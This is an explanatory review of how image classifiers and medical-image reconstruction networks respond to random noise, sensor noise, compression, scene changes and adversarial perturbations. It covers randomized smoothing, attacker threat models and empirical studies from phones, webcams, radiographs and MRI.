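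A network that tolerates independent noise can also fail when that noise is altered slightly. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% of pictures correctly at the benchmark's heaviest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was only 10% on versions of these noisy pictures saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. In one example, the label changed from "space shuttle" to "submarine". Even without an attacker, JPEG compression adds a structured distortion because it processes blocks of pixels together.

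### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the link between noise and distance to build a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds separately drawn Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs an existing classifier on each, and returns the label that most copies receive. This combined system is called the smoothed classifier.

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below

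R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. R is the certified radius.

This is because moving the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Some copies may then leave the region with the winning label, and the most can leave when that region is a half-space and the picture moves straight toward its boundary. After a move of length R, the winning label's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/s). This lower bound stays above one half until R reaches s × Φ⁻¹(p).

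With s = 0.1 and 99% agreement (p = 99%), the certified radius is 0.23, so no perturbation smaller than 0.23 can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The same number appeared at the start of the section as the distance to an error for an ordinary classifier with a flat boundary and a 1% error rate in noise. This distance is about one grey level per value on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.15 of a grey level per value on a 224 by 224 colour picture.

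More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the underlying classifier less accurate. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks for particular noise levels and tested them on single noisy copies of images. Accuracy was 94.8% at s = 0.025, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. A vote over many copies can be more accurate than a prediction from a single copy, but the trade-off remains.

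Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee depends on sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is above 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.8 times s. Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their criticism is fair when modest noise is used to look for rare errors in an ordinary classifier, but smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a radius of only a few times s. For a CIFAR-10 picture, certifying a radius one tenth as long as the noise would take roughly half a billion copies, all with the same label, and a larger picture would take far more.

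Dziedzic and Krishnan reported in 2020 that combining smoothing with adversarial training gave the best proven robustness. The guarantee covers any change below the certified L2 size, whatever produced it, but not a shadow or a small rotation, which can easily have an L2 size many times larger.

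## Does a small size show that a distortion is realistic?

A small size shows that a distortion barely changes the picture, but not that anything in the world would produce it. Random noise almost never points in the direction needed to fool a model, even when it is the right size. So although many adversarial perturbations are smaller than the noise that cameras constantly add and people ignore, cameras rarely produce them.

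### Three meanings of "realistic"

People who call a distortion realistic can mean that independent noise could produce it by chance, that an ordinary physical process such as a change in lighting could produce it, or that someone could make it on purpose.

Whether a distortion is realistic depends on whether it has to arise by chance or can be made deliberately. An adversarial perturbation of 8 grey levels has practically no chance of arising from independent noise, but anyone who has the network's weights and can edit the image file can easily make one. Goodfellow, a co-author of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), argues this in a dissenting passage of the paper. The set of inputs that the fast gradient sign method picks out has zero volume, so random draws would never land on it, but an attacker can find these inputs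 reliably because the method is predictable.

### Everyday changes can be much larger

A distortion doesn't have to be small to be realistic. Suppose the sun comes out and every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture rises by 25 grey levels. The L2 size of this change is about 38, roughly three times that of an adversarial perturbation of 8 grey levels. Real sunlight brightens some areas more than others, but changes of this size happen every day.

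Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. If the left half of the picture is black and the right half white, the shift changes only one column of 224 pixels. All 672 values in that column change by the full 255 grey levels, so the L2 size is about 26, twice that of the 8-level perturbation.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that closeness by a pixel norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. Small size may likewise be neither necessary nor sufficient for a distortion to be realistic.

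### Unlikely as noise, common as weather

The opposite inference also fails. A distortion that independent noise would practically never produce can still be common.

If noise independently moves each of an image's 150,528 values up or down by a fixed amount, with equal chances, the probability that they all go up is about 1 in 10^45,313. The probability that the changes match the signs of a particular adversarial perturbation is the same. Yet pictures often get brighter, because sunlight acts on all the pixels together. A tiny probability under independent noise therefore rules out only independent noise as the cause.

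So it matters whether correlated distortions tend to point in harmful directions. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested two patterns that computer-graphics artists use for natural-looking textures. Gabor noise adds up copies of a small striped patch at random positions. Perlin noise blends random slopes on a grid, and the researchers then turned the result into bands. Four numbers control the look of each pattern, and Co and colleagues chose them at random, without using any information about the network.

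They added 1,000 patterns of each kind, and 10,000 patterns of independent noise, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The maximum change was always 16 grey levels. The table shows the share of photographs that Inception v3, a convolutional network, then got wrong. It got 22.3% wrong without any added pattern.

| Added pattern | Least harmful pattern | Median pattern | Most harmful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
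| Independent noise | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor noise | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin noise | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

The independent noise changed every value by the full 16 levels, so before any cut-off at black and white, no pattern within the limit could have a larger L2 size. The extra effect of the Gabor and Perlin patterns must therefore come from their arrangement. But correlation alone isn't enough, because the weakest Gabor pattern did less harm than any of the independent noise.

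The Perlin pattern that was most harmful to Inception v3 also caused errors in other networks. VGG-19 got 86.7% of the photographs wrong, and a network with adversarial training got 45.9% wrong. Broad Gabor stripes tended to be much more harmful to the adversarially trained network than fine ones were, which fits the finding that adversarial training helps against fine patterns and can lower accuracy in fog.

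Co and colleagues' experiment shows that correlated distortions can do far more harm than independent noise, even when no one has tailored them to a network. But the patterns came from computer graphics and did not model any particular camera or scene, so the experiment leaves open whether the distortions of real cameras and scenes do the same.

### Nature samples but does not search

Many physical processes have few degrees of freedom, meaning that a few numbers describe everything they can do. For a straight shadow, these might be its position, angle, width and darkness. Even a few degrees of freedom can help an attacker. By the formula for random subspaces, a search over combinations of ten random directions finds an error at about a third of the size at which random noise causes one. The formula is only a rough guide for shadows, which are not random directions.

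That smaller size also depends on someone searching for the best combination, whereas the sun and clouds set a shadow's position and darkness independently of the classifier. In Co and colleagues' experiments, a typical Perlin pattern made Inception v3 misclassify 57.7% of photographs, but for 93.6% of photographs, at least one of the 1,000 patterns worked. A search that used the network's earlier outputs to choose the next pattern needed fewer than ten queries on average per successful attack.

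Frequent sampling can make up for some of this. If each of the shadow's four numbers has ten noticeably different settings, there are 10,000 combinations, and a camera running at 30 pictures a second takes that many pictures in under six minutes. Those pictures won't include every combination, because shadows move slowly, but many cameras over many months might record most of them. No amount of sampling would be enough for independent noise, which has about 10^45,313 possible patterns even with only two settings per value.

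### Rare errors and many frames

For the same reason, an error rate that looks low in a test can mean many errors in use. Suppose a classifier processes 30 video frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. If it gets 0.1% of them wrong, it makes 108 errors an hour on average.

If the frames were independent, an error would occur about once every 33 seconds, and two in a row about once every nine hours. A system that waits for several frames to agree before it acts would remove nearly all of these errors.

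In real video, consecutive frames show nearly the same scene in nearly the same light, so their errors are not independent. A shadow that causes an error in one frame is probably still there in the next. The average stays at 108 wrong frames an hour, but one hour's errors could all come in a single run of 3.6 seconds, and another hour might have none. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, and waiting for a few frames to agree would not help during such a run. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing how long the errors last as well as the error rate per frame.

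### What attackers are free to do

A limit on the size of deliberate distortions makes sense only if real attackers have to respect it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that they rarely have to. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit and look for a plausible case of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
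| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to get past copyright detection |
| Anything that looks normal to people | A disguise that gets past face recognition while guards are watching |
| Anything with the required content | Spam in an image, or working malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, for example to avoid detection for longer. But if a subtle change doesn't work, they can use an obvious one. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video oddly, because viewers will put up with it.

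A common example in the research is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs already fall over in the wind, so the car must cope with missing signs anyway. They also argue that a driver trying to evade a speed camera would do better with a spray meant to make the licence plate unreadable to people too, because a person may review the photograph and correctly read a subtly altered plate that the camera misread.

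Attackers may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which someone submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which makes this attack easier. In one comparison they cite, a defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of the inputs came from attackers who kept to the size limit.

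They also tested a digit classifier that was then the best at resisting changes of up to 77 grey levels per pixel. When they drew lines at random places and angles across the digits, the median number of tries before an error was six. When they altered only the background, they could cause an error every time. The digits stayed readable, but raising the size limit to allow these background changes wouldn't fix the test, because the higher limit would also allow changes that turn one digit into another.

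This argument is strong against the claim that a system is secure if it resists small perturbations. It is weaker as a claim about all attackers, because it depends on a failure to find examples in 2018, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that a convincing one might be found. It also doesn't show that small perturbations are unrealistic, since someone who can edit the file can still use them, though they usually have easier options.

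### Three defences of size limits

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Goodfellow also co-wrote, calls the pixel-norm limit "highly limited" but defends it as a test of worst-case behaviour. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A deliberate search might find the failure. Such a rare failure can matter because 10,000 cameras running for an hour each at 30 frames a second process about a billion frames.

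If a strong search finds no error, chance probably won't produce one either, at least within the size limit. But finding an error doesn't show how often it would occur, because the search can find errors that noise would cause once in a billion frames as well as errors that noise would cause once in 10^32,690 frames.

Carlini and colleagues also say that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. This is plausible for attackers who can do everything the small-perturbation attacker can, and more. It doesn't follow for a person with a sticker or for a cloud, because neither can set each pixel separately.

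Another defence is that the limit sets a minimum standard. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that a model for security-critical use should at least withstand changes this small. They accept that the limit is too weak, because real attackers don't keep to it, and also too strong, because it assumes the attacker has complete control over the input.

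The minimum is reasonable if meeting it doesn't make the model worse in other ways, but adversarial training has lowered accuracy in fog and under changed contrast, which a car is sure to encounter. A model that meets the minimum for one norm may not meet it for another. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten models from RobustBench, whose usual score is measured with a limit on the maximum change to any pixel. Their robustness was 12.3 percentage points below that score when averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points below it under each model's worst norm.

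Small perturbations help researchers understand models, and of the defences for studying them, this one depends least on realism. Mangal and colleagues imagine an image classifier that labels a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in the picture. The ball is a poor reason for the label even when the picture does show a dog. Similarly, if a pattern that means nothing to people changes the label, the network must be relying on something people would not accept as a reason, even if the pattern never occurs outside a computer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for studying worst cases in language models. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to this defence, and suggest presenting more of this research as work on machine learning instead of security.

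### Limits on the cause instead of the pixels

Researchers increasingly treat natural variation as a separate problem from adversarial perturbations. *RobustBench* (2020) measures worst-case accuracy under small perturbations, but for common distortions it measures average accuracy across types and strengths. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), Robey covers adversarial perturbations in one part and differences between training data and real data in another, where he uses models of natural variation to train networks.

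Mangal and colleagues describe a way to set a precise limit on a distortion without limiting how much the pixels change. For rotation, a tester can limit the angle. The same works for brightness. If the whole picture can become at most 25 grey levels darker or brighter, there are only 51 whole-number settings, including no change. A tester can try them all and find the exact worst case, which nobody can do for small changes to 150,528 separate values.

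## Does the noise of real sensors ever act like an adversarial perturbation?

Sensor noise can change a classifier's answer between two frames that look identical to people. Researchers have recorded this with a phone, webcams and a microscope. In most of these cases, the picture was probably so close to a decision boundary that noise with no special direction could push it across. Some programs that turn medical scanner measurements into pictures also react strongly to tiny computed changes, but it is unclear whether a working scanner ever produces such changes.

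### How a sensor adds noise

A camera sensor is a grid of cells that turn light into electric charge. Light arrives in separate particles called photons, which free electrons in the cells they hit. The camera measures how many electrons each cell has collected.

Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel collects a slightly different number in each exposure, even when the scene is steady. The standard deviation of this variation, called photon shot noise, is the square root of the average count, so a pixel holding 10,000 electrons varies by about 100 electrons, or 1%. If the pixel can record at most 10,000 electrons, that is about 2.6 grey levels.

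The circuits that measure the charge add another error, called read noise, which is often a few electrons in a modern sensor. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding 3 electrons of read noise to the 100 electrons of shot noise gives a total of only 100.04. In a deep shadow with 10 electrons per pixel, shot noise is about 3 electrons, so read noise matters just as much.

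Cells also differ slightly in sensitivity and in the value they give in complete darkness, which produces fixed-pattern noise. A 1% spread in sensitivity would match the shot noise in the example, though cameras measure and subtract much of the fixed pattern. The pattern is the same in every frame, so it can't make a label flicker while the camera is pointed at a still object. It is more like a faint universal perturbation added to every picture from one camera, but it hasn't been optimized to fool a classifier.

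Row noise arises because the cells in a row often share circuitry, so a small voltage error shifts the whole row together and leaves faint horizontal stripes that change from frame to frame. In a 224 by 224 colour picture, a row has 672 values. If the direction towards the boundary consisted entirely of horizontal stripes, row noise would be about 26 times (the square root of 672) as strong along it as independent noise of the same RMS change. If that direction were unrelated to rows, the two would be about equally strong on average.

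The figure of 2.6 grey levels is for pixel values that are proportional to light. Ordinary pictures use a tone curve, close to light raised to the power 1/2.2, which brightens the shadows and amplifies the noise in them. The table applies that curve to a pixel with a full scale of 10,000 electrons.

| Electrons collected | Shot noise in electrons | Grey levels before tone correction | Grey levels after tone correction |
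|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.26 | 1.4 |

The tone curve happens to make shot noise nearly equal across the picture. In dim light the camera amplifies a weaker signal, so the noise grows. If full scale corresponds to only 625 electrons, the shot noise at full scale is 25 electrons, or 4%, which is about 10 grey levels before the tone curve and 4.6 after it.

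So even a well-lit picture can have more noise than the computed change of one grey level that brought CLIP's accuracy close to zero. Camera noise doesn't routinely cause misclassification because its direction is random. By the flat-boundary law, independent noise of 1.2 grey levels makes 1% of frames wrong only if the nearest misclassified image is about 0.011 away. For a typical photograph on CaffeNet, the estimated distance was 0.20, about 18 times as far.

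### What the camera's processing does to the noise

The image signal processor changes the size and pattern of the noise. Each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour, so the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. A cell that reads too high distorts the estimates around it, which turns single-pixel noise into small coloured blotches. Noise reduction averages similar neighbours, which removes fine grain better than broad blotches. Sharpening then amplifies the remaining differences, especially at edges.

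JPEG compression adds its own distortion. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Each rounding error spreads over all 64 pixels in the block.

Most classifiers also take a much smaller picture than the camera produces, and shrinking the picture can make the noise far weaker. Reducing a photograph of 12 million pixels to 224 by 224 combines about 240 pixels into one. If the program averages them all, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel drops by a factor of about 15, from 2.6 grey levels to 0.17. Noise in blotches wider than a pixel averages out less, and some programs sample only a few of the pixels, which keeps more of the noise.

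In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) tested how much phones and their image processing affect a network's labels. They fixed five phones to a mount in a darkened room, photographed pictures of bottles and bags on a computer screen, and classified all the photographs with one network, MobileNetV2. They then processed the raw files from two of the phones in several ways. They counted a picture as unstable if the network labeled at least one version correctly and at least one clearly wrong.

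| What differed | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Phone (five models) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| Software that converted the raw file (two programs) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |

The last three rows involve no new exposure, so they add no new sensor noise and every difference comes from processing. Cidon and colleagues describe their examples of pictures in different formats as almost identical to the naked eye. They found no sign that the phones' processors or operating systems caused much instability.

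An adversarial perturbation is designed to cause errors, but JPEG compression corrected some labels while making others wrong. Accuracy was half a percentage point higher at the lowest JPEG quality than at the highest. Changing the conversion software had a more one-sided effect. Based on the published figures, about 9.5% of the pictures were classified correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Adobe Photoshop. The two programs can also render colour and contrast differently, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

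The network also got barely half of the converted pictures right, so many of them were probably near a decision boundary. Further training on pictures with added distortions, chosen to make the network's answers more stable, cut the instability between phones by up to about 75%.

### Labels that change while nothing moves

Two photographs from the phone experiment better isolate the sensor's effect, because a Samsung phone took them one second apart without being touched. MobileNetV2 labelled one "bubble" and the other, correctly, "water bottle". Cidon and colleagues attribute such cases to the random noise that a sensor always adds.

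Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno argue in *Really natural adversarial examples* (2021) that adversarial examples arise in the real world without an attacker. They kept the camera, object and lighting fixed, recorded about a hundred frames of video, and had a network classify each frame.

Their first test used a microscope and a slide of diatoms, algae that biologists count to judge water quality. They cropped the camera's greyscale frames to 416 by 416 pixels around a single diatom. They used YOLOv2, a network that finds and names objects, which they had trained on diatoms. In 33 of 90 frames, the network confused a *Cymbella* diatom with *Cocconeis*. The paper reports this as a success rate of 63%, but 33 of 90 is 37%, and 63% is the share of frames without the error.

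To test everyday objects, Pedraza and colleagues pointed a webcam at a ballpoint pen and later at a whistle. They classified the frames with Xception, a network trained on ImageNet that takes 299 by 299 pixel images. In one test, it labelled the pen "revolver" in 60% of the frames and mostly "fountain pen" in the others. They accept "fountain pen" as a reasonable answer. With a different webcam, Xception mislabelled nearly half the frames of a pen.

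They also computed adversarial perturbations for frames that the networks had classified correctly. On the diatoms they used HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predictions and fooled the detector on 69 of the 90 frames. On the webcam pictures they also used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both use gradients, and all three attacks succeeded on every frame. The table gives the average L2 distances.

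| Scene | Between video frames | HopSkipJump | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diatom | 6.80 | 2.07 | not used | not used |
| Pen | 3.89 | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pen, slightly different angle | 3.97 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Whistle | 2.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pen, second webcam | 3.09 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The misclassified frames were roughly three to six times as far from the reference frame as the closest computed examples were from their originals. One passage in the paper describes the computed noise as larger, but all the published distances show that it was smaller.

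The sizes are less certain in grey levels. The L2 figures fit a 0 to 1 scale, on which 3.89 is a typical change of 1.9 grey levels per value. But the signal-to-noise ratio the paper reports for the same frames implies a typical change of about 6.5 grey levels, so the ratios between the distances are safer to use than the sizes themselves.

#### What the distances measure

The distance between two frames differs from the distance to the nearest error. Pedraza and colleagues measured how far the misclassified frames of the diatom video were from its first frame. But every frame has its own noise, so correctly classified frames were probably just as far from the first. The measured distances support this because they varied by only about 0.02 around 6.80, and random noise has almost the same length in every draw.

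We should therefore expect the natural distances to be larger, but it is surprising how small the difference is. Suppose a correctly labelled frame of the pen were 0.69 from the nearest error, with a flat boundary. Independent noise that separates two frames by 3.89 has a standard deviation of only about 0.0075 in any one direction. To cross the boundary, the noise would have to land some 90 standard deviations from its average, which would not happen in even one of a hundred frames, let alone 60.

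One possible explanation is that the nearest errors were much closer to the original pictures than the ones the attacks found. Pedraza and colleagues stopped each search after 100 steps, and they note that some attacks take up to 20,000 to reach very small perturbations. The distances for DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack are also oddly constant, between 0.67 and 0.71 in every webcam test. Rounding the altered pictures to whole grey levels when saving them could explain this. Rounding alone moves a resized picture of this size by about 0.59, so the measured distance might stay near that value even if the true perturbation were much smaller.

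The other possibility is that the frames differed by more than independent noise. Webcams compress their video and adjust exposure automatically, and lamps flicker slightly. Such changes affect many pixels together and might have lined up with the direction towards the boundary. Sutton and colleagues suggest from their theory that random perturbations affect image classifiers quite differently from natural changes in the environment. A fixed camera removes most natural changes, but perhaps not all.

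A simple experiment could distinguish these explanations by averaging many frames to remove most of the noise, adding computer-generated independent noise of the same strength, and counting how often the label changes. If the label flickers as often as in the video, the scene was just very close to a boundary. If it hardly flickers, the camera's noise has a harmful structure.

#### Adversarial examples or borderline pictures?

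The researchers' choice of scenes makes the borderline explanation more likely. For the webcam tests, they watched the network's answers live while they moved the object, and started recording at a position where the label flickered. They also explored the microscope slide by hand for suitable spots. They were searching for images whose labels ordinary noise could change, though not for a particular noise pattern.

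The error rates fit this too. If the boundary is flat, an error rate of 37% means that the noise-free picture is only about a third of a noise standard deviation from the boundary. At 60%, the noise-free picture is on the wrong side, and noise sometimes moves it back to the right one. An object can be that close to a boundary because it resembles something in another class. Pedraza and colleagues say that the whistle, which was labeled "cup" from some angles, does look a bit like a cup from those angles.

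These frames aren't adversarial examples if the perturbation has to be computed by somebody, but Pedraza and colleagues use the term for any failure between near-identical pictures with no evident cause. The attacks caused the pen to be labelled "paddle", "projectile", "letter opener" and "speedboat", and the same labels appeared without an attack when the pen was in similar positions. The frequencies of the wrong labels were also positively correlated between natural and computed cases, most clearly for DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Noise and attacks therefore probably moved images across the same decision boundaries.

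The 37% and 60% describe scenes picked for flickering, so a user should not expect those rates. The phone experiment, which started from an ordinary collection of pictures, found some instability within a single phone model, though much less than between models. In most of the pictures on which the phones disagreed, MobileNetV2 had similarly low confidence whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect near a boundary. In some others, it had high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another, which a small change near a boundary doesn't easily explain.

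### Radiographs with realistic flaws

Medical images can pick up noise, blur and compression before they reach a classifier, and the details that matter can be very faint. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, tested a network for detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. They degraded 640 radiographs in dozens of ways, mostly in software. The table gives their signal-to-noise ratios for blur and JPEG as approximate grey levels.

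| Change to the radiograph | Typical change in grey levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.0% |
| Noise, identical in all three colour channels | 1 | 91.1% |
| Noise, identical in all three colour channels | 2 | 89.1% |
| Blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel | about 1.9 | 84.2% |
| Blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels | about 3.5 | 76.3% |
| Noise, drawn separately for each channel | 6 | 82.2% |
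| Noise, identical in all three colour channels | 6 | 77.3% |
| Strongest JPEG compression | about 6 | 76.6% |

Structure again mattered as much as size. Blur lowered the score by nearly eight points, while noise with about the same typical change lowered it by three, probably because blur erases the thin line of a fracture. The two types of noise give a cleaner comparison because they have the same L2 size. A radiograph is grey, so the network receives three identical copies of it as red, green and blue. Noise that is identical in all three channels adds up when the network combines them, while noise that differs between channels partly cancels out.

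For a linear classifier that treats the channels alike, noise that is identical in all three channels should have √3, or about 1.7, times the effect of separate noise in each. The measurements come close to that. Identical noise of 2 grey levels gave 89.1% accuracy, while separate noise gave 89.7% at 3 grey levels and 88.9% at 4.

Noise mostly made the network report fractures that weren't there, rather than miss real ones. At 6 grey levels of identical noise, it still found 88% of the fractures, down from 91%, but only 70% of the fractures it reported were real, down from 92%.

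Contrast enhancement, which some viewing software applies to help human readers, had the opposite effect. At the strongest setting, the network found only 54% of the fractures. An accuracy figure alone would not show this difference, which matters because a missed fracture is usually worse for a patient than a false alarm.

Lin and colleagues also gave the network screenshots of radiographs, which people take in busy hospitals. Accuracy fell to between 78% and 86%, depending on the viewing program and the resolution. A much subtler change, using a different formula to convert the scanner's 12-bit values to 8 bits, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The few labels that flipped were for radiographs on which the network's scores for "fracture" and "no fracture" were already close, much like the diatoms and the pen.

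### Tiny changes to scanner measurements

A classifier has to have a boundary somewhere, so some pictures will always be close to it. Programs that reconstruct medical pictures don't need such a boundary. An MRI scanner measures the strengths of wave patterns that together make up a picture, and a program works backwards from those strengths to the picture. Slightly different measurements should give a slightly different picture.

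Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the measurement as

y = Ax + n

where x is the picture as a list of numbers, A is the measuring process, n is noise and y is what the scanner records. A full scan is slow and uncomfortable, so hospitals often measure only some of the wave patterns. Many different pictures then fit the same measurements, and the program needs some other way to choose among them.

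Compressed sensing, the main classical method for fast scans, picks the picture that minimizes

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term is small when the picture agrees with the measurements. The second, R(x), is small when the picture is simple in a chosen sense, such as needing few wavelets (short wave patterns used as building blocks). The number λ sets the balance between the two. A learned method replaces all or part of this formula with a neural network trained on pairs of measurements and good pictures. Learned methods ranked first in the two reconstruction contests that Heckel and colleagues cite, from 2020 and 2024.

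Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, a preprint whose final version appeared in 2020, built an adversarial test for such networks. Given a network f, their program searches for a small change r to the picture that makes

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible. The change passes through the simulated scanner before it reaches the network. They can also search for changes to the measurements directly. They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, which builds pictures from X-rays taken at many angles.

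Three of the MRI networks were highly unstable, and one CT network was moderately unstable. A network called Deep MRI was tested with three perturbations of increasing size, all nearly invisible in the original picture. The largest distorted the reconstruction so badly that a doctor would reject it. The smallest is more worrying because it produced a wrong picture that still looked anatomically plausible.

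In a test of AUTOMAP, which learns the whole process of turning measurements into an image, a small heart symbol was added to a brain scan. As the perturbation grew, the symbol faded from the reconstruction and eventually disappeared. Both the perturbation and the damage looked like ordinary white noise, a familiar flaw in MRI images that would not alert anyone.

Compressed sensing reconstructed the same perturbed scans almost unharmed. This comparison is limited because Antun and colleagues had computed the perturbations for the networks, and such perturbations may not transfer to another method. A fair comparison would compute a separate worst case for each method, then add random noise of the same size to both. Antun and colleagues only wanted to rule out that reconstructing those scans was impossible, and the compressed sensing result does that.

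Recovering fine detail may require some instability. Suppose two patients' pictures differ by a small tumour with an L2 size of 1, but the fast scan misses most of the relevant wave patterns, so their measurements differ by only 0.01. Any method that gets both pictures right, learned or classical, has to turn that difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1. A method that amplifies the difference much less will miss the tumour. With this much amplification, though, a measurement error that happened to match the 0.01 difference could add a tumour or erase one.

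The experiments partly fit this trade-off. Antun and colleagues also inserted card symbols and letters into the images to see whether they survived reconstruction. Deep MRI reconstructed them clearly, although it was highly unstable under tiny perturbations. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on images of ellipses, lost all of them. Networks that were very stable in one of these tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

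#### Could a scanner produce such changes?

Antun and colleagues argue that sensor noise could act like an adversarial perturbation. Scanner noise and faulty equipment disturb the measurements, while slight movements and differences in anatomy change the image. Together, these might produce a very specific harmful change that is hard to model in advance, so only a fully stable method would be safe.

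This shows that a harmful change is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is. A scan of 256 by 256 points with a third of them measured has about 22,000 complex numbers, or 44,000 real numbers. If the scanner's noise is independent from one measurement to the next, typically only about 1/209 of its length lies along any single harmful direction. The danger would be greater for a network that has many harmful directions or amplifies a single one enormously. Antun and colleagues searched for the worst case, which can't show how often the artefacts occur, and they accept that large statistical tests might find them to be infrequent.

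The geometric argument doesn't apply to errors that affect many measurements together. Heckel and colleagues point out that the measuring process A is only partly known if the patient moves, the scanner departs from its planned sampling path, or the magnetic field is uneven. These structured errors are a more plausible source of trouble than electronic noise. Only tests on real scans can show whether they line up with a network's harmful directions.

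In at least one test, a network handled a structured distortion from real hardware better than a classical method did. Heckel and colleagues reproduce images from a scanner with a very weak magnetic field, whose hardware caused a vertical streak in images reconstructed with the standard inverse Fourier transform. AUTOMAP, the same type of network that had failed under a computed perturbation, produced images without the streak from the same raw data. However, the scanner and task differed from those in the worst-case test, and the comparison was with the inverse Fourier transform, which is a simpler method than compressed sensing.

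Ordinary use can also make reconstructions worse, even without unusual noise. Some MRI machines let the operator choose how much to measure in each scan, and more measurements ought to give a better picture. But when Antun and colleagues gave the networks more measurements per scan than they were trained for, the reconstructions got worse for DAGAN, an MRI network, and for both CT networks.

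## Do ordinary changes in a scene fool classifiers without an attacker?

Ordinary changes in a scene fool classifiers fairly often. When the camera moves a little, an object turns or the exposure changes, classifiers switch from a right answer to a wrong one in a few percent to more than half of cases, depending on the change and the model. People barely notice many of these changes, but most of them alter the pixels far more than an adversarial perturbation does.

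### A shift of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by one pixel, about the smallest movement possible in a stored picture. They did not search for a harmful shift. In one version of the test, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then repeated this with the square one pixel further along. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the network's top label changed.

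| Network (software package) | Square cut from the photograph | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

These figures include changes from one wrong label to another. The black-background figures are also a bit unfair, because the networks had not trained on small pictures in black frames. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) made this objection and shifted ordinary crops instead. It found that more accurate networks withstand shifts better, whereas Azulay and Weiss had concluded that modern networks withstand them less well. The figures for the cut-out square are a better guide to how a network behaves in normal use.

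Shifting an image can change a convolutional network's answer because most networks keep only some of their responses, for example every second one, to save computation. The network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so if it kept every response, a shift should only move them. Suppose a detector responds only when an eye is exactly at its center. If the network keeps only the responses at even positions, it registers an eye at position 10 but misses the same eye at position 11. InceptionResNetV2 discards responses at so many stages that only shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction are certain not to change its answer, which is 1 in 3,600 of all possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the early layers of several networks, where a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

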